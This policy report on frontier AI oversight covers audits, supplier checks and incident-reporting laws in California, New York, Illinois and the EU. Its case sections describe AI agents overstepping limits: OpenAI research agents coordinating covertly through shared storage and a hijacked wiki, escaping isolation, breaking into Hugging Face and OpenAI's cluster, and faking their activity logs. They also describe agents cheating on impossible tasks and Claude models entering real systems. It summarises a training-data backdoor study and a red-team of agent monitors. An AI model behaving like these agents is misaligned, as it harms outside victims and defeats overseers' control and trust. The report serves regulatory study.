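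Two differences limit how much of the benefit would carry over. A smoke reading is a number with a legal limit, so a repeat measurement can expose a false one. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a framework's threshold is sensible, so paying them for accuracy on that question would make little sense. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors. If only three teams can do the work and one has just helped the developer design its tests, only two are left to choose from at random. Central payment would still help, even if the supervisor had to choose the auditor directly.

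### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has carried out one of the most detailed outside investigations of a developer so far. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked under.

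OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice, and the extra time changed the results. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board where the agents coordinated the attack. They then learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was usually the name of an agent that had organised much of the work, and not a stage of some project as they had thought.

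Nobody could have read all this material, because most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to finish 1,300 of them. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the reviewing agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign of deliberate lying but could not rule it out. An auditor could avoid the problem by using another company's model, but the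 developer would then have to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded its own investigation, its planned fixes and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The last exclusion mattered because, by 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents a day later. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from that period.

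OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

METR also depends on good relations with developers, and its investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this pressure affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. Even without a fee, METR had something to lose by offending the company, much as an auditor in Gujarat did. A legal right of access would remove most of that pressure, because the next investigation would no longer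 depend on the developer's reaction to the last one.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR and Redwood's assessment informed the company's own analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not see that document before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. A reader could easily mistake the mention of outside experts for an endorsement.

### Evaluators who stay

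Longer stays allow different work, such as trying to defeat a developer's safeguards. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks earlier in 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that the tester had to imagine being an evil version of Claude that wanted to secretly run copies of itself.

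In a September 2026 essay that AI Central summarises, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded third-party evaluators. An embedded evaluator could watch decisions as they happen, which makes it harder for a company to tidy up its records before an audit. The evaluator could also notice gradual changes, such as a safety review that shrinks from a week to an afternoon.

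Anyone who works inside a company for long enough may start to think like its staff. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, moves them to another site after at most seven years. Those inspectors also work for the government, which gives them legal powers and a career that doesn't depend on the plant. A voluntary evaluator has neither unless the agreement with the developer provides something similar.

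A developer can also end voluntary access at any time. In the same week as Amodei's essay, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. A few days earlier, US Representative Greg Casar had complained that the company would not release logs of several cybersecurity incidents (Casar, 2026). A company can have good reasons to refuse such requests, but under a voluntary arrangement it decides for itself whether those reasons are good enough.

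Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments legally require developers to use external evaluators. The Decoder reports that Amodei wants compulsory third-party tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wants a government agency to be able to block a model that fails.

AI Central objects that such duties favour the largest developers, which can afford compliance staff, and that open-weight developers have no central organisation where an evaluator could be based. The $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws already exempts small companies from the most expensive duties. The second objection applies to volunteer projects but not to a company such as Meta, which has released the weights of many models and has offices where evaluators could work. They could examine its training and testing before release, although nobody can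 supervise what happens to the weights afterwards.

### How much confidence should an audit give?

An auditor who spends six days reviewing selected transcripts and one who spends a year inside the company could both call their report an independent assessment. To make this difference visible, Miles Brundage, now head of a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The levels are based on how much an auditor can see and how far the auditor has to take the company's word.

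At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The upper levels need technical tools that don't yet exist.

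METR's investigation would probably rank near the bottom of this scale, despite the investigators' skill, because OpenAI selected the data and the team relied partly on the company's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts. A level describes how thoroughly an auditor could investigate, not how safe the developer is, and a careless reader could confuse the two.

Lawmakers could use the scale to set the depth of an audit without prescribing tests. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Existing standards cover matters such as gathering evidence and staying independent, but not how many transcripts to sample or whether an auditor needs to run the model. An amendment could require AAL-1 in 2028 and AAL-2 in 2030, provided a public body kept the definitions up to date.

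Few organisations could do even the first of these well today. Research groups such as METR, Redwood and Apollo understand the models but are small, and most of their work so far has depended on developers' goodwill. Large accounting firms have thousands of staff who know how to check internal controls, but little experience of testing whether a model is hiding what it can do. Illinois allows an accounting firm to hire the specialists it lacks, so mixed teams seem most likely. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to identify possible auditors before 2028. California's registry could open as much as a year after the first Illinois audits are due, so it may come too late to help developers choose an auditor.

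A law can expand auditors' access more easily than their expertise. It could give auditors the right to choose their own samples, interview staff in private, run the models and report a serious danger directly to the supervisor. A developer would have to provide some staff time and computing power, but these rights would make each of the few qualified auditors more useful.

### Checking the developer's own suppliers

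Section 500.11 of Part 500 requires a bank to check the companies it depends on. None of the three state laws imposes a similar duty on frontier developers, although they also rely on outsiders for computing power, training data, software and tests.

Two outside products contributed to the July incident. OpenAI's agents installed software through Artifactory, a tool that stores packages of code. According to Wijk and colleagues, it is not explicitly designed to keep users' activity separate, and agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used its storage to exchange messages. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises from outside OpenAI. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the instructions require, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. A supplier review might have caught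 both problems by checking whether users of the storage tool could see each other and whether every exercise had a solution.

Suppliers can also lose data. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen information, including the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business customers, from Mixpanel, a web analytics company it used. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. No model weights were stolen, but a cloud host that stores them would be a much more attractive target.

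Data contractors expose developers to a risk that banks hardly face, because the model is trained on what the contractors supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 malicious documents in the training data of models with up to 13 billion parameters. That was enough to make the models produce gibberish whenever their input contained a trigger phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed as the models and their training data grew. Gibberish is harmless, and frontier models are much larger, but the experiment suggests that one dishonest worker at a contractor could supply enough malicious data to compromise a model.

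The following checks are illustrative.

| Supplier | What could go wrong | What the developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Its staff or an intruder copies the weights | Who can reach the machines, and who holds the encryption keys |
| Data contractor | A worker plants or leaks material | Workers' identities, subcontractors, and a sample of each delivery |
| Software supplier | Agents use the product to escape or communicate | Whether the product separates its users, tested with hostile agents |
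| Outside tester | Working jailbreaks or an unreleased model leak | The tester's devices, storage and deletion of data |

Section 500.11 relies on contracts, and a frontier developer may have little bargaining power in the most important ones. A few large companies provide most rented computing power, and some of them also invest in AI developers or compete with them. A single customer can't easily demand to inspect their data centres. If the law required every large developer to obtain the same terms, a provider would have to accept them or lose all of those developers' business. The developers could then share one inspection instead of each sending its own team.

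A legislature could adapt section 500.11 with the following wording, which is illustrative. Each large frontier developer shall follow a written policy for suppliers that can reach its model weights, training data, unreleased models or agents. Under the policy, the developer shall:

1. list these suppliers and what each can reach, and rate them by the harm that a failure could cause;
2. set minimum security requirements, including multi-factor login and encryption of stored weights;
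3. check each high-risk supplier before signing a contract and every year afterwards;
4. require suppliers to report any unauthorised access within 24 hours; and
5. set security requirements for outside testers and auditors that protect information without limiting what they may examine or conclude.

Testers and auditors need separate treatment from other suppliers because their job is to find fault with their customer. A developer can reasonably insist that they use secure devices, since losing a laptop containing jailbreaks could do real damage. But a developer could also use security as an excuse to obstruct an audit, for example by banning notes and then disputing the auditor's memory of the documents. The supervisor could prevent most such disputes by approving one set of security rules for all auditors, including secure storage for their notes on the developer's premises.

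## What must be reported to the supervisor, and how fast?

When a supplier tells a developer about a break-in, the current state laws often don't require the developer to tell the supervisor, even if the intruder copied a frontier model.

A reporting rule has seven parts: the trigger (the kind of event a company must report), the moment the clock starts (such as when the company discovers the event), the deadline, what the report must contain, who receives it, who else may see it, and what the company must send later. A weakness in one part can undo the rest, since even a one-hour deadline achieves nothing if the trigger leaves out the event.

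Reporting rules are new in AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted them for general-purpose systems by July 2025.

| Part | California | New York | EU Act and Code | Section 500.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | A "serious incident" | An attack that is likely to do material harm, involves ransomware or is reportable elsewhere |
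| Clock starts | On discovery | On determination, or on learning enough for a "reasonable belief" | Under the Code, when the provider learns its model was involved | On determination |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days | 72 hours; 24 hours for extortion payments |
| Content | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | The same | Under the Code, the chain of events, harm, cause and response | Whatever the DFS form requires |
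| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | DFS |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | The same; DIGIT may share with other agencies | Confidential; the Commission may share under agreements with other countries | Covered by exemptions from public-records law |
| Follow-up | Optional amended report | The same | Under the Code, updates every four weeks and a final report | Continuing duty to update |

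Illinois uses New York's two deadlines. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), all three states define a critical safety incident identically.

New York's reporting deadline for frontier developers improves on the one for banks in section 500.17, which starts to run only when a bank determines that an incident has occurred. A developer's 72 hours can also start when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal finding. However, it has no duty to look for incidents.

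The 24-hour rule has two weaknesses. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", but most events count as critical safety incidents only after they have hurt someone. If thieves copied a model's weights and were about to use them in an attack, the developer might have no duty to warn anyone until the first injury. The developer can also choose to warn another suitable authority, such as the police, instead of DIGIT, so DIGIT might not hear for another two days.

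### The Hugging Face attack

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended many of the AI agents running on them to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May one agent left a note in a shared storage tool asking the others for a missing file, and the tool gradually became a message board. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet. An internal team noticed signs of both problems in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July security response did not know about the message board.

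On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the storage tool. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and then rebuilt the tool, which erased the message board. OpenAI resumed testing how well its models could hack. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

The test consisted of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 looked for the answers elsewhere. On 9 July one broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Over the next few days agents got into dozens of servers at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and took a limited amount of private data. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. No human had told them to attack Hugging Face. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably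 unauthorized", but it also considered the goal of solving the exercise.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system but did not link the system to OpenAI. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and, on 21 July, the public.

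J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen asked what had happened between Hugging Face's detection and OpenAI's. OpenAI's August account partly answers this. From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) calls for standardised incident reporting. If Hugging Face had given an earlier warning to a supervisor with contacts at every developer, that period might have been shorter.

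### Similar cases at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it went public, and neither had noticed the break-ins, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

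When the models saw signs that their targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, while a newer research model stopped of its own accord, but only after it had compromised a company's application. Mission Local reports that Meta has also disclosed cases of unauthorised access by its AI systems.

In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it.

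| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's three intrusions | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | First messages 12 May; attack from 10 July | April | Spring |
| Developer identified it | 20 July | 24 July | Date not public |
| Victims told | By 21 July | From 27 July | Date not public |
| Made public | 16 July by Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 30 July | 5 September |
| European Commission told | Before OpenAI went public | Before Anthropic went public | Date not public |

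### Did the state laws cover the attack?

California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but the same question would arise under their identical wording.

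| Trigger | Decisive words | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or copies the weights without permission | "results in death or bodily injury" | No, because it injured nobody |
| A catastrophe happens | "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No, because the harm was far below the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds |
| The developer loses control of a model | "causing death or bodily injury" | No, because it injured nobody |
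| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

Snow was right about the triggers that require harm. They are deliberately narrow. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

The deception trigger is harder to dismiss. Arnold and Llerena considered it in July and found every element uncertain. The agents might have deceived OpenAI or simply used every means they could find to finish the task. The link to catastrophic risk looked weakest, because the attack did limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties.

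Evidence published since then strengthens the case for a report. METR's investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deceiving the developer. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. A lawyer for the state could quote that as an admission of increased risk, though OpenAI could reply that "dangerous" is much less severe than "catastrophic".

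SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception trigger, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior". This is narrower than Mission Local's description of the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI. The secret messages had also begun during training, before the July test. The exclusion therefore probably wouldn't have excused OpenAI from reporting.

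The deception trigger could support a duty to report, but OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument against one. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings. The underlying mistake, as Arnold and Llerena point out, is that the law requires a developer to establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, although officials need the report to find out about both.

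If the trigger applied, OpenAI's deadline in California would have been 4 August, 15 days after it connected its agents to the attack. The deadline under New York's law would have been 23 July. DIGIT could try to argue for a much earlier date, because OpenAI staff saw the messages and the internet access in late May. A report by the end of May would have come about six weeks before the attack. But it would be hard to show that those early signs alone established a reasonable belief in a greater risk of catastrophe.

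Section 500.17 would have been easier to apply in one respect, because a firm does not have to decide whether its software deceived anyone. If a bank's software crashed one of the bank's servers and then took control of a group of its computers, the bank would have to decide whether this was likely to do material harm to its operations. However, the DFS test centres on the regulated firm and its own operations, and a frontier developer also needs a duty to report what its models do to people outside the company.

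### Did EU law cover it?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. The legal texts support both claims.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" harms including death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Stolen data and login details could count as harm to property or a breach of privacy law, but neither category clearly covers them.

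The Code of Practice removes much of this doubt by giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline is shorter for a breach than for a death, presumably because officials may still be able to limit the damage from a breach.

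OpenAI's five days would have run from 20 to 25 July. According to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public. OpenAI therefore appears to have met the deadline. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July, so its five days would have ended on 29 July. It published the incidents on 30 July, so a notice that morning would have been a day late, but an earlier one could have been on time.

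Whether OpenAI had to report the attack may have depended on which models happened to take part. TNW points out that Article 55's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that led the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack to the Commission.

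One of Anthropic's three intrusions raises this problem, because an internal research model carried it out without help from a released one. The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" before a model reaches the market, but the exemption does not cover real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about what happens when a model escapes a laboratory test and so turns it into a real-world one.

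The German wiki case shows a different gap. None of the Code's deadlines clearly applied, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission anyway. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. In September OpenAI promised a disclosure framework and called for industry standards on reporting such behaviour.

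### Four cases under New York's definition

The next table applies the RAISE Act's definition to four hypothetical events.

| Event | Must the developer report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A spy copies the weights, but nobody gets hurt | No | Theft counts only if it causes death or injury |
| A model hides its actions from monitors during ordinary use | Sometimes | The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
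| A model escapes a test environment but harms no outsider | Usually not | Loss of control requires an injury, and an escape need not involve deception |
| Staff find a near miss in logs from months ago | Usually not | A near miss hurts nobody, so only the deception trigger could apply |

The theft is the most worrying omission, because nobody can take back a stolen model. If a thief used it to injure someone two years later, the theft would become reportable, but the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

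When a model deceives its developer in ordinary use, it can be difficult for the developer to judge whether the deception made a catastrophe more likely. A coding agent that deletes a failed test result to hide a mistake has deceived its developer and interfered with monitoring, but it has probably not increased the risk of catastrophe. An agent that hides copies of itself on company computers probably has increased that risk. In cases between these two, a developer that prefers not to report will often find a plausible reason not to.

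An escape can happen without any deception. People had told Claude that no outside connection existed, but they had left one open, and Claude reached outside systems through it. A developer could have this happen ten times in a month and owe DIGIT no report if its models never reached anyone else's systems.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or because a safeguard worked. New York's reporting deadline would run from when staff found the old logs, so a late discovery would not be a violation. Anthropic did not discover its April intrusion, which did reach an outsider, until July, after a competitor's disclosure prompted a search. A developer that never searches its records will have fewer incidents to report than one that does, although it may have had more.

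### How many reports would a wider rule produce?

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody gets hurt. They would also require reports of unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures. They argue that requiring reports of so many kinds of event is reasonable as long as each report is short.

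One objection is that trivial reports would overwhelm officials. This happened to some extent after the EU's privacy law took effect in May 2018 and required companies to report many data breaches within 72 hours. That September, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

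Frontier AI has far fewer companies. If ten developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, roughly the total that California's lawsuit alleges at OpenAI, DIGIT would receive about 15 reports a week. A small team could read that many short notices, but investigating even one properly could take months.

The wording of the reporting trigger matters more than the number of companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Requiring a report on every run would have been useless, whereas a rule covering only unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems would have produced three reports, one for each organisation entered.

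Aviation shows that a large volume of reports can be useful if companies and staff don't fear the consequences of reporting. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers send around 100,000 reports a year to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, many of them about near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules, but NASA runs the reporting system and removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

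New York's system gives developers less reason to be candid, because the RAISE Act requires DIGIT to consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer. According to act legal, the European Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. New York could go further and waive penalties for near misses that a developer reports promptly, while keeping them for concealment and for harm to outsiders.

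The following triggers are illustrative.

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An imminent danger to life from a frontier model, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet | 24 hours, to DIGIT and the emergency services |
| Theft of weights, entry into an outsider's systems without permission, or an agent disabling its monitors | 72 hours for a short notice; 30 days for a full report |
| An escape that reaches no outsider's systems, or another near miss | A list every three months |
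| Any of these events found in old records | The same deadline, counted from discovery, with a yearly search of test records |

The short notice would let staff concentrate on stopping the incident. The full report could then include details that current laws don't require, such as how long the developer took to notice the incident, what warnings it had missed and when it told the victims.

Under these triggers, OpenAI would have had to notify DIGIT about Hugging Face by 23 July at the latest, and Anthropic by 27 July. Neither company could have avoided a report by arguing about deception. But the internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in late May might have appeared only on a quarterly list, after the attack. Moving all unintended internet access into the 72-hour group would have given DIGIT a warning around the end of May, but it would also have produced many more reports about harmless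 configuration mistakes. That trade-off seems worthwhile for models with strong hacking abilities, and less so for others.

DIGIT probably can't change the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, but it could try to require a separate list of near misses under section 1429. The EU's Code already calls for data on related near misses, though only in reports on serious incidents.

### Summaries of internal-use risk

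The quarterly summaries that the state laws require could give officials information before anything goes wrong. They cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from a large developer's internal use of its models. In California, the developer can choose "another reasonable schedule", according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. In New York, it needs DIGIT's agreement to report on a different schedule.

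The word "any" weakens the duty, because a developer that carries out no assessment in a quarter may have nothing to summarise. Its framework must describe how it assesses internal-use risk, but could provide for only one assessment a year. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying reports to assessments without setting minimum standards for them rewards companies for doing fewer or weaker assessments. A simple fix would be to require at least one assessment each quarter, including a list of the most capable models in use and the safeguards on each.

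The RAISE Act does not define "internal use", so it is also unclear whether the phrase includes training and testing. A developer could argue that it means only staff using a model for their work. On that reading, OpenAI could have left out its research agents.

Even a complete summary can arrive late. If New York's law and DIGIT's current timetable had applied in 2026, OpenAI's summary for April to June would have been due on 30 July, nine days after the company disclosed its role in the attack. Quarterly summaries are much better suited to slow changes, such as staff gradually giving agents more access, than to emergencies.

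California's original bill would have made these risk assessments public, but the legislature changed it late in the process, and the summaries now go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. New York lets DIGIT pass summaries to other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena criticise states that restrict such sharing, because federal agencies are often better placed to act on a threat to national security.

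### Reports from staff and the public

Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did, and outside researchers found the German wiki. A supervisor that hears only from developers would have learned of both later. California and New York also accept incident reports from the public, but DIGIT must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Anyone filing a report has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. On 16 July Hugging Face could have described the intrusion in detail but would have struggled to show that a frontier model had deceived its developer.

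Employees can know much more, but California's whistleblower protections cover only those whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of a developer's staff. Freelancers and board members aren't protected either, according to San Francisco Public Press, and late amendments removed contractors. An ordinary engineer who noticed the message board in May might not have qualified for protection.

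To be protected, an employee must also reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. New York's Act has no comparable protection or channel for staff.

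The EU has separate reporting channels for different groups. Staff and contractors of model providers can report anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider. Members of the public have a complaints tool, but it requires them to identify themselves and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A member of the public who discovered something like the German wiki therefore could not use the tool to complain that OpenAI had failed to report it.

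### What California has received

California has required developers to report critical safety incidents since 1 January 2026, but it has not published how many reports it has received. Its first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Attorney General must start publishing a similar summary of reports from employees on the same date. Individual incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

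Legislators have had trouble finding out more. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports. A lack of incident reports would not show whether developers are complying, because a developer could comply fully for years without a reportable incident. The quarterly summaries are a better test. If a large developer had sent none by August, officials could at least ask whether it had agreed to assess internal-use risk and on what schedule.

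Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they consider how to sort incoming reports one of the state's most important early choices. Publication will also be difficult, because California and New York must both combine and anonymise the information, and there are only a handful of large developers. The public would learn very little from a total of one incident, but a useful description of it would probably identify the company. New York's first annual report is due in 2028.

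## Do detailed rules reduce risk or only produce paperwork?

From 2027 the public will be able to read summaries of the incidents that developers reported to California, but the summaries will not show whether the law prevented any incidents. Critics of detailed rules predict that companies will fill in the forms and otherwise carry on as before. Looser rules can have the same result, since a company can also write a frontier AI framework without changing what it does.

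### The case for detail

A company that knows exactly what the law requires can plan for it. Governor Hochul used this argument against the legislature's version of the RAISE Act, although the final text mostly removed the broad duties instead of spelling them out. Schuett and colleagues agree that specific rules usually give more certainty, but they think frontier developers are rich enough to cope with little of it. They add that a long list of technical requirements can be expensive to interpret.

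Detailed rules also treat companies alike. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the company complained that the state had singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has. Coglianese and Crum would instead watch a company more closely if its systems had already caused trouble, for example by requiring more frequent monitoring or official approval of its safety plan. A law could combine the two approaches by setting the same minimum for every company and adding duties after a serious incident.

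Detailed rules are also easier to enforce. Schuett and colleagues describe checking compliance with a specific rule as mostly mechanical, and DFS has found it easier to prove that a login control is missing than that a risk assessment is poor. But a small team of inspectors may spend its time on missed deadlines because they are easy to prove, and never ask whether a company's safety thresholds make sense.

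The best argument for detailed rules is probably competition. Schuett and colleagues worry that developers in a race will give up safety to win. Suppose a company is willing to spend two more weeks testing a model, but expects to lose $50 million in sales if its rival releases first. A rule that makes both companies test removes this reason to hurry, but only if the law covers the rival and breaking the rule costs more than $50 million. That is far above any single fine in the state laws.

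### The case against it

John Bailey of AEI and many others object that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. DFS took 15 months to turn its first draft of the Part 500 amendments into a final text, and firms then had up to two years to comply. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in about six months. The best solution is to put fast-changing details in a document that an agency can revise quickly, and to keep the statute for what changes slowly, such as who must log in and how.

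American nuclear regulation is a warning that fixed rules can fail even when experts write them. Regulators began with specific requirements for power plants. According to Schuett and colleagues, these proved burdensome but did not prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979, and from the 1990s the regulator moved towards broader principles. Because the US military had developed the technology, the government initially knew more about it than industry did, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

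The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's complaint about a "compliance mindset" is the classic statement of the objection that detailed rules lead to box-ticking. Coglianese and Crum, who favour flexible rules, warn that those can fail in the same way. Without continuing oversight, they write, a company may "go through the motions" and produce plans that change nothing. Box-ticking is therefore a reason to inspect companies properly under either kind of rule.

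The Chamber also feared false confidence. A frontier developer could pass every test on an official list and tell customers that the state has found its model safe. A supervisor can reduce this danger by publishing what the tests left out and by refusing to treat a pass as a defence if the model later causes harm. DFS took a similar position when it refused banks a safe harbour.

Rules can also protect big companies from smaller competitors. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) argues that management-based regulation in particular could leave a few giant firms in control of the US market. Its main evidence is that a few companies already dominate most American industries, but that doesn't show that this kind of regulation caused their dominance.

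Fixed costs are a stronger reason for the worry, and they apply to detailed rules as well. If a safety programme costs $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 2% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 billion spends 0.02%. The state laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties, but a company just above that line would still spend about 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the $50 billion developer.

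Schuett and colleagues doubt that officials know enough to write good detailed rules. That is a good reason for officials not to invent capability tests, but it matters less where they can copy a rule that already works elsewhere, such as the one on multi-factor login. A supervisor also writes a rule once and revises it only occasionally, but needs expertise every year to judge each company's own plan.

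### When a planning rule makes sense

Coglianese and Lazer suggest choosing between the kinds of rule according to how cheaply the government can measure the harm, or something that closely tracks it, and how much the regulated companies differ from one another and change over time. The table shows which kind of rule their analysis points to in each case, other things being equal.

| | Companies similar, technology stable | Companies varied, or technology changing |
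|---|---|---|
| **Harm cheap to measure** | Prescriptive or outcome-based | Outcome-based |
| **Harm hard to measure** | Prescriptive | Management-based |

If officials can measure the smoke from a chimney, they can set a limit and let each factory decide how to meet it. If every factory uses the same furnace, they can require a particular filter. When they can do neither, the companies probably know more than the government about how to reduce the harm, and a planning rule is meant to use that knowledge.

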